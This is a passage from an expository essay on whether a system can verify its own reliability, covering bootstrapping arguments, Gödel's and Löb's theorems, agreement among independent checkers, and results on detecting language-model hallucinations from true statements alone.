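Alston pointed out a more worrying limitation in 1993. If crystal-ball gazing were reliable, a crystal gazer could use the same kind of argument to show that it was. The argument therefore doesn't help anyone tell a reliable source from an unreliable one, which a system must do to find its own faults. Thomas Reid made a similar point in the eighteenth century, when he ridiculed trying to find out whether a man is honest by asking him.

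### A fuel gauge that confirms itself

Jonathan Vogel illustrated the problem with an example in 2000. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence that it is reliable. She sees that the gauge reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. She then notes that the gauge and the tank agree. After doing this on many days, she concludes from the gauge's perfect record that it is reliable, which Vogel called bootstrapping.

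Roxanne's reasoning has clearly gone wrong somewhere, because she never looked in the tank. *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (Cohen, 2010) gives a version with coloured cards. A man testing his colour vision looks at a card that seems red, concludes that it is red, and counts this as a success. If red things always looked green to him, he would score just as well. The test could reveal that colours kept changing as he looked, but it would miss any consistent fault.

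A line of arithmetic shows why Roxanne's record is worthless. The odds that the gauge is reliable, after she has seen the record, are

odds before × P(perfect record if reliable) / P(perfect record if unreliable)

Her method produces a perfect record in either case, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay the same.

Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, calls such a procedure a "no-lose investigation". The investigator starts with no good reason to believe the conclusion, but she knows that the procedure will count as justifying it if it is true and will not give her any reason to reject it. Titelbaum argues that no correct theory of justification should allow this, apart from a few odd cases such as memory loss. In his example, a king who wants to know whether his jester is a ladies' man orders him to tell stories of his conquests. The jester must tell true stories if he has them and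 invent convincing ones if he does not, so the king learns nothing about him from the stories.

A language model that marks its own answers is in a slightly better position than Roxanne. Gemma, the model that Kumaran and colleagues tested, approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so its marks did carry some information. Overall it approved 90.7% of its answers. If a system knew the other two figures, it could work out its accuracy, a, from that total:

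0.907 = 0.98a + 0.68(1 − a)

This gives about 76%, close to the true figure of 75.5%. If Gemma had approved 80% of its wrong answers, however, the same total would mean that only 59% of its answers were right. The researchers used an answer key to find out how often Gemma approved wrong answers. Having Gemma mark more of its own answers would not have revealed that rate.

Bootstrapping can also make a system overconfident in a source that is reliable. Cohen discusses an example from Jonathan Weisberg in which Starla knows that the *Times* is reliable. She reads the first sentence of today's paper, believes it, counts it as another success for the paper, and becomes slightly more confident in the next sentence. Cohen points out that she already expected the first sentence to be true, and that she learned only its content by reading it.

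### Ways to stop the regress

Externalists deny that a believer has to show that a source is reliable. In the best-known version, reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone has checked the process. A robot with a good distance sensor would then know how far away things are, and the regress would never start.

Vogel designed Roxanne's story as an objection to reliabilism. Her gauge and eyesight are reliable, and reasoning from many cases to a general rule usually is too, so the view seems to imply that she can use bootstrapping to learn that the gauge is reliable. Reliabilism also gives engineers little help with maintenance, because being told that a robot has knowledge if its sensor works does not help them find out whether the sensor works.

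Coherentists accept the circle and argue that beliefs can support one another. On this view, Roxanne's beliefs about the fuel and the gauge become justified together when they fit well enough. James Van Cleve objected that she could still reach this state by the same steps, without looking in the tank. Similarly, a knowledge base can contain both the false statement that birds have wheels and the statement that its sources on birds are excellent.

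Another reply comes from Wittgenstein's last notebooks, published as *On Certainty*. He compared some propositions to hinges, which must stay still for a door to turn. Crispin Wright developed this into the view that we are entitled to take certain things for granted without evidence, because no inquiry could begin otherwise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics answer that this makes it practical to trust our senses but does not show that they are accurate. Similarly, it gives an engineer a sensible reason to switch a robot on, but no way to find out which of its sensors is faulty.

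Fallible checks that can contradict one another are more useful for that purpose, and none of them has to be beyond doubt. If Roxanne pushes a dipstick into the tank and it comes out dry while the gauge reads "full", at least one of them is wrong. The dipstick may be faulty too, but she can compare its reading with the number of litres the pump delivers when she fills the tank.

Three such checkers can even reveal how accurate each of them is, without an answer key. Suppose that they judge the same yes-or-no claims, make their mistakes independently, and are as accurate on true claims as on false ones. If two of them are right with probabilities p and q, the share of claims on which they agree, A, satisfies

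2A − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Three checkers form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. If the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the claims, the checkers could be right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

The equations have one other solution, in which the checkers are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Agreement alone cannot rule this out, so the system has to assume that its checkers do better than chance.

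Independence matters even more. Suppose one checker is right 90% of the time, while the other two are copies of a program that is right 70% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the good checker on 66% of the claims. The equations then rate both copies as perfect and the good checker as right only 66% of the time, so a system that trusted this result would discard its best checker and keep the two copies.

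### What Gödel and Löb proved

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that an important kind of mathematical system cannot prove that its own methods are sound. Such a proof might otherwise have been more reliable than fallible checks.

His second incompleteness theorem concerns a formal system F, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof that a computer could apply. F must be consistent, which means that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. It must also contain enough elementary arithmetic. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers, has enough. Gödel gave every statement A a code number, ⌜A⌝, so that "F has a proof of A" becomes a statement about numbers, Prov(⌜A⌝). The consistency of F then becomes the statement that F has no proof of 0 = 1:

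Con(F) = ¬Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝)

If a formal system F meets these conditions, it does not prove Con(F), the statement that F is consistent, according to the theorem as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*.

In 1955 Martin Löb published a related theorem about individual statements. For any statement A in the language of F,

F proves "Prov(⌜A⌝) → A" if and only if F proves A.

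The arrow means "if … then", so the statement in quotation marks means "if F has a proof of A, then A is true". Asserting this for every A amounts to saying that F's proofs can be trusted. Löb's theorem shows that F proves the statement only for those A that it proves anyway. For example, unless F proves the Collatz conjecture, it cannot prove that any proof it might give of the conjecture would be correct.

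Both theorems depend on how Prov expresses provability. Logicians usually require three conditions:

- If F proves A, then F proves Prov(⌜A⌝).
- F proves that if A → B and A are both provable, so is B.
- F proves that if A is provable, then Prov(⌜A⌝) is provable too.

Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's. Suppose F proves Con(F), the statement that Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝) is false. In ordinary logic a false statement implies anything, so F also proves "Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝) → 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, F then proves 0 = 1. But F also proves that 0 is not 1, so it is inconsistent. A consistent F therefore cannot prove Con(F).

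F's inability to prove its own consistency is a smaller loss than it sounds. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that it is consistent. Even if a sound system could prove its own consistency, the proof would not reassure anyone, because an unsound one could produce it too, just as the man in Reid's example could say he is honest whether or not he is.

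Another system may be able to prove that F is consistent, but only with some assumption that F lacks. Someone who doubts the axioms of set theory is unlikely to be reassured by a proof that uses stronger ones. The proof about con-leche, the Lean kernel that Breitner developed with Claude, had to assume that set theory is consistent, because a proof from Lean's axioms alone would have established that those axioms are consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out unless they are inconsistent.

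Neither theorem prevents a system from finding particular errors. If F is inconsistent, a program that works through all possible proofs will eventually find a proof of a contradiction. Lean's developers did not need a consistency proof to fix the bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The theorems also don't make it harder to check whether a given proof follows the rules.

Gödel's theorems are even less relevant to a language model's knowledge of birds. They assume a consistent system, but a language model contradicts itself, and most of what it needs to check does not involve formal proof. The theorems do not rule out a system testing 300 of its beliefs and estimating how many of the rest are wrong.

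### Learning from true statements alone

A more recent theorem deals directly with false statements by language models. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether a program could learn to detect hallucinations by reading only true statements, which resembles pretraining on a library without errors.

They describe the problem as a game. There is a numbered list of possible worlds, which may be endless, and each world is the set of statements true in it. An adversary picks one world, K, as the real one, and a set, G, of everything the language model might say. The model hallucinates if any statement in G lies outside K.

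At each step the adversary reveals one statement from K. It may reveal statements in any order and repeat them, but every statement in K must appear at some point. The detector can also check whether a statement belongs to G or to any of the possible worlds. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if all its guesses are right after some finite number of steps, though the detector has no signal that it has reached that point.

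Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector can succeed in every such game if and only if a program could identify K itself from the same list of true statements. Computer scientists have studied such identification since E. Mark Gold's work in 1967, and it is impossible for most collections of possible worlds.

One half of the proof is simple. If a program can identify K, the detector treats the program's current guess as the truth and checks a few more of the model's statements against it at each step. Once the guess is right, the detector will eventually find any false statement in G.

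The other half shows that a detector could be used to identify K. If a candidate world lacks a statement that is true in K, the program can reject it when that statement appears on the list. But a candidate that contains all of K plus some falsehoods will never conflict with the list, so the program treats it as a language model and runs the detector on it. The detector eventually reports hallucinations, and the program moves on to the next candidate that neither test has rejected.

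Gold studied a family of possible worlds that shows why true statements may not be enough. Imagine an endless list of bird species, where the only statements are "species 1 has wings", "species 2 has wings" and so on. Either every species has wings or only a finite group does, and that could be any finite group. The language model outputs the claim that every species has wings.

The adversary begins by repeating "species 1 has wings". If species 1 were the only one with wings, the model would be wrong about all the others, so a successful detector must eventually answer "hallucinating". When it does, the adversary adds "species 2 has wings" and repeats both statements until the detector answers "hallucinating" again, which it must eventually do because those two might be the only species with wings. The adversary then adds species 3 and continues in the same way.

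If this continues forever, every species eventually appears on the list. All of them have wings, and the model was right all along. But the detector has answered "hallucinating" infinitely many times, so it never settled on the right answer. A detector that waits longer before answering "hallucinating" does no better, because the adversary also waits longer before adding the next species.

Detection becomes possible when the detector also gets negative examples. The adversary now goes through all possible statements and correctly marks each one true or false. The detector answers "not hallucinating" until it meets a statement that is marked false and belongs to G, and from then on it answers "hallucinating". If the model ever says anything false, the adversary will reach that statement after a finite number of steps. The method works for every countable collection of possible worlds, meaning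 any collection that can be put in a numbered list.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, found that negative examples help models write as well as help detectors judge. A model can easily avoid hallucinating by saying very little, but for most collections, a large class of models cannot learn from true statements alone to produce every true statement and no false ones. With negative examples, this becomes possible for any countable collection.

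### Whether the labels must come from people

Karbasi and colleagues conclude that expert feedback is "critical and fundamentally necessary" for detecting hallucinations automatically. If they were right, Sutton's goal of a system that maintains its own knowledge would be unachievable for most kinds of knowledge.

The theorem does not support such a strong conclusion, because it does not specify who or what marks a statement as false. A robot that predicts it will reach a wall in 40 steps but arrives after 37 has produced a negative example without an expert, and so has a program that fails a test. Karbasi and colleagues leave other forms of feedback as an open question.

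True statements can also supply negative examples if they include denials. Suppose the list of bird facts includes "species 7 has no wings" whenever that is true, so that each possible world contains either a statement or its denial, but never both. Then no world can contain all the truths of another plus some falsehoods. Every wrong candidate will eventually conflict with the list, so the system can identify K by checking for contradictions. Real text leaves out most denials. A zoology book may say that moa had no wings, but it will not mention that they had no wheels. Davidson and colleagues saw the effect of such gaps when models learned the name of a new drug but still accepted the old one.

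In the theorem, every false statement eventually gets a label, but a robot that relies on failed tests can label only what it can test. Neither the robot nor an expert could label a false statement about something that left no evidence.

The theorem also assumes that every label is correct. In practice, a faulty test can give a wrong label, as when a robot decides that a locked doorway is not a doorway. With the simple method that Karbasi and colleagues use in their proof, a single true statement marked false would make the detector flag an accurate model forever. They list the effect of wrong labels as a question for future work. A practical system would have to repeat its tests and weigh the results, so it would again depend on fallible checks with different sources of error.

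Even with perfect labels, the theorem guarantees little. The detector gives a single verdict on everything the model might say, and that verdict is already known for every current language model, since they all say some false things. The detector finds an error only by looking up a statement that already has a label, so it cannot use what it has learned about moa to judge a statement about kiwis. The theorem sets no limit on how long this may take. It also assumes that the real world stays the same, so it could not represent the change of prime minister in July 2026.

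Karbasi and colleagues chose some of these simplifications to strengthen their negative result. If a detector fails with unlimited time and an error-free library, it is unlikely to succeed with less time and a worse library. The same simplifications weaken the positive result, because real systems have neither. They also exclude the error that worried Sutton in 2001, such as someone typing "birds have wheels" into the library. The theorem would then no longer apply, because it assumes that every statement in the library is true. Kalavasis and colleagues go further and do not count a false statement as a hallucination if the model learned it from an error in its training data.

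So the result gives Sutton some support. It shows that agreement with true text can be too weak a standard, no matter how much text there is, and that a system may also need to learn what is false. It leaves open whether the system can learn enough of this through its own tests.

### Whether people are in a better position

People cannot prove that their senses are reliable without using them, and Gödel's theorem applies to any formal system they adopt. In this respect a person has no advantage over a machine. Alston remarked that asking someone else to look at a goldfinch "hardly changes the logic of the situation", since the other person also has to use their eyes.

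An independent check can bring more mistakes to light. A colour-blind person can pass Cohen's card test every time, and may learn about the condition only when friends see two colours where he sees one. He could confirm it with an instrument that displays the wavelength of light as a number. Reading the number requires sight, but not the ability to tell red from green. Alston conceded that a single observation may require trust only in some narrower ability, such as seeing objects nearby. The argument becomes circular only when someone tries to justify all the senses at once, and nobody needs to do that to find a fault in colour vision.

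Having many people helps for the same reason. They observe from different places, learned from different teachers, and often want each other to be wrong. Two researchers who examine different moa skeletons may both make mistakes, but probably not the same one.

A thousand copies of one language model add no such variety, and even models from different companies can make the same errors, as Davidson and colleagues found with share prices.

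People also share errors. Consulting more backgammon experts about slotting would only have produced the same mistaken advice. TD-Gammon could expose the mistake because it learned by playing games instead of from the experts.

These examples suggest that people's advantage is the variety of their checks, and machines could have it too. A robot can carry sensors that work on different physical principles, and a laboratory can measure the same protein by its glow and by its weight. Someone still has to make sure the checks really differ, because two checkers that share code, like lean4lean and Lean's official kernel, can also share a bug.
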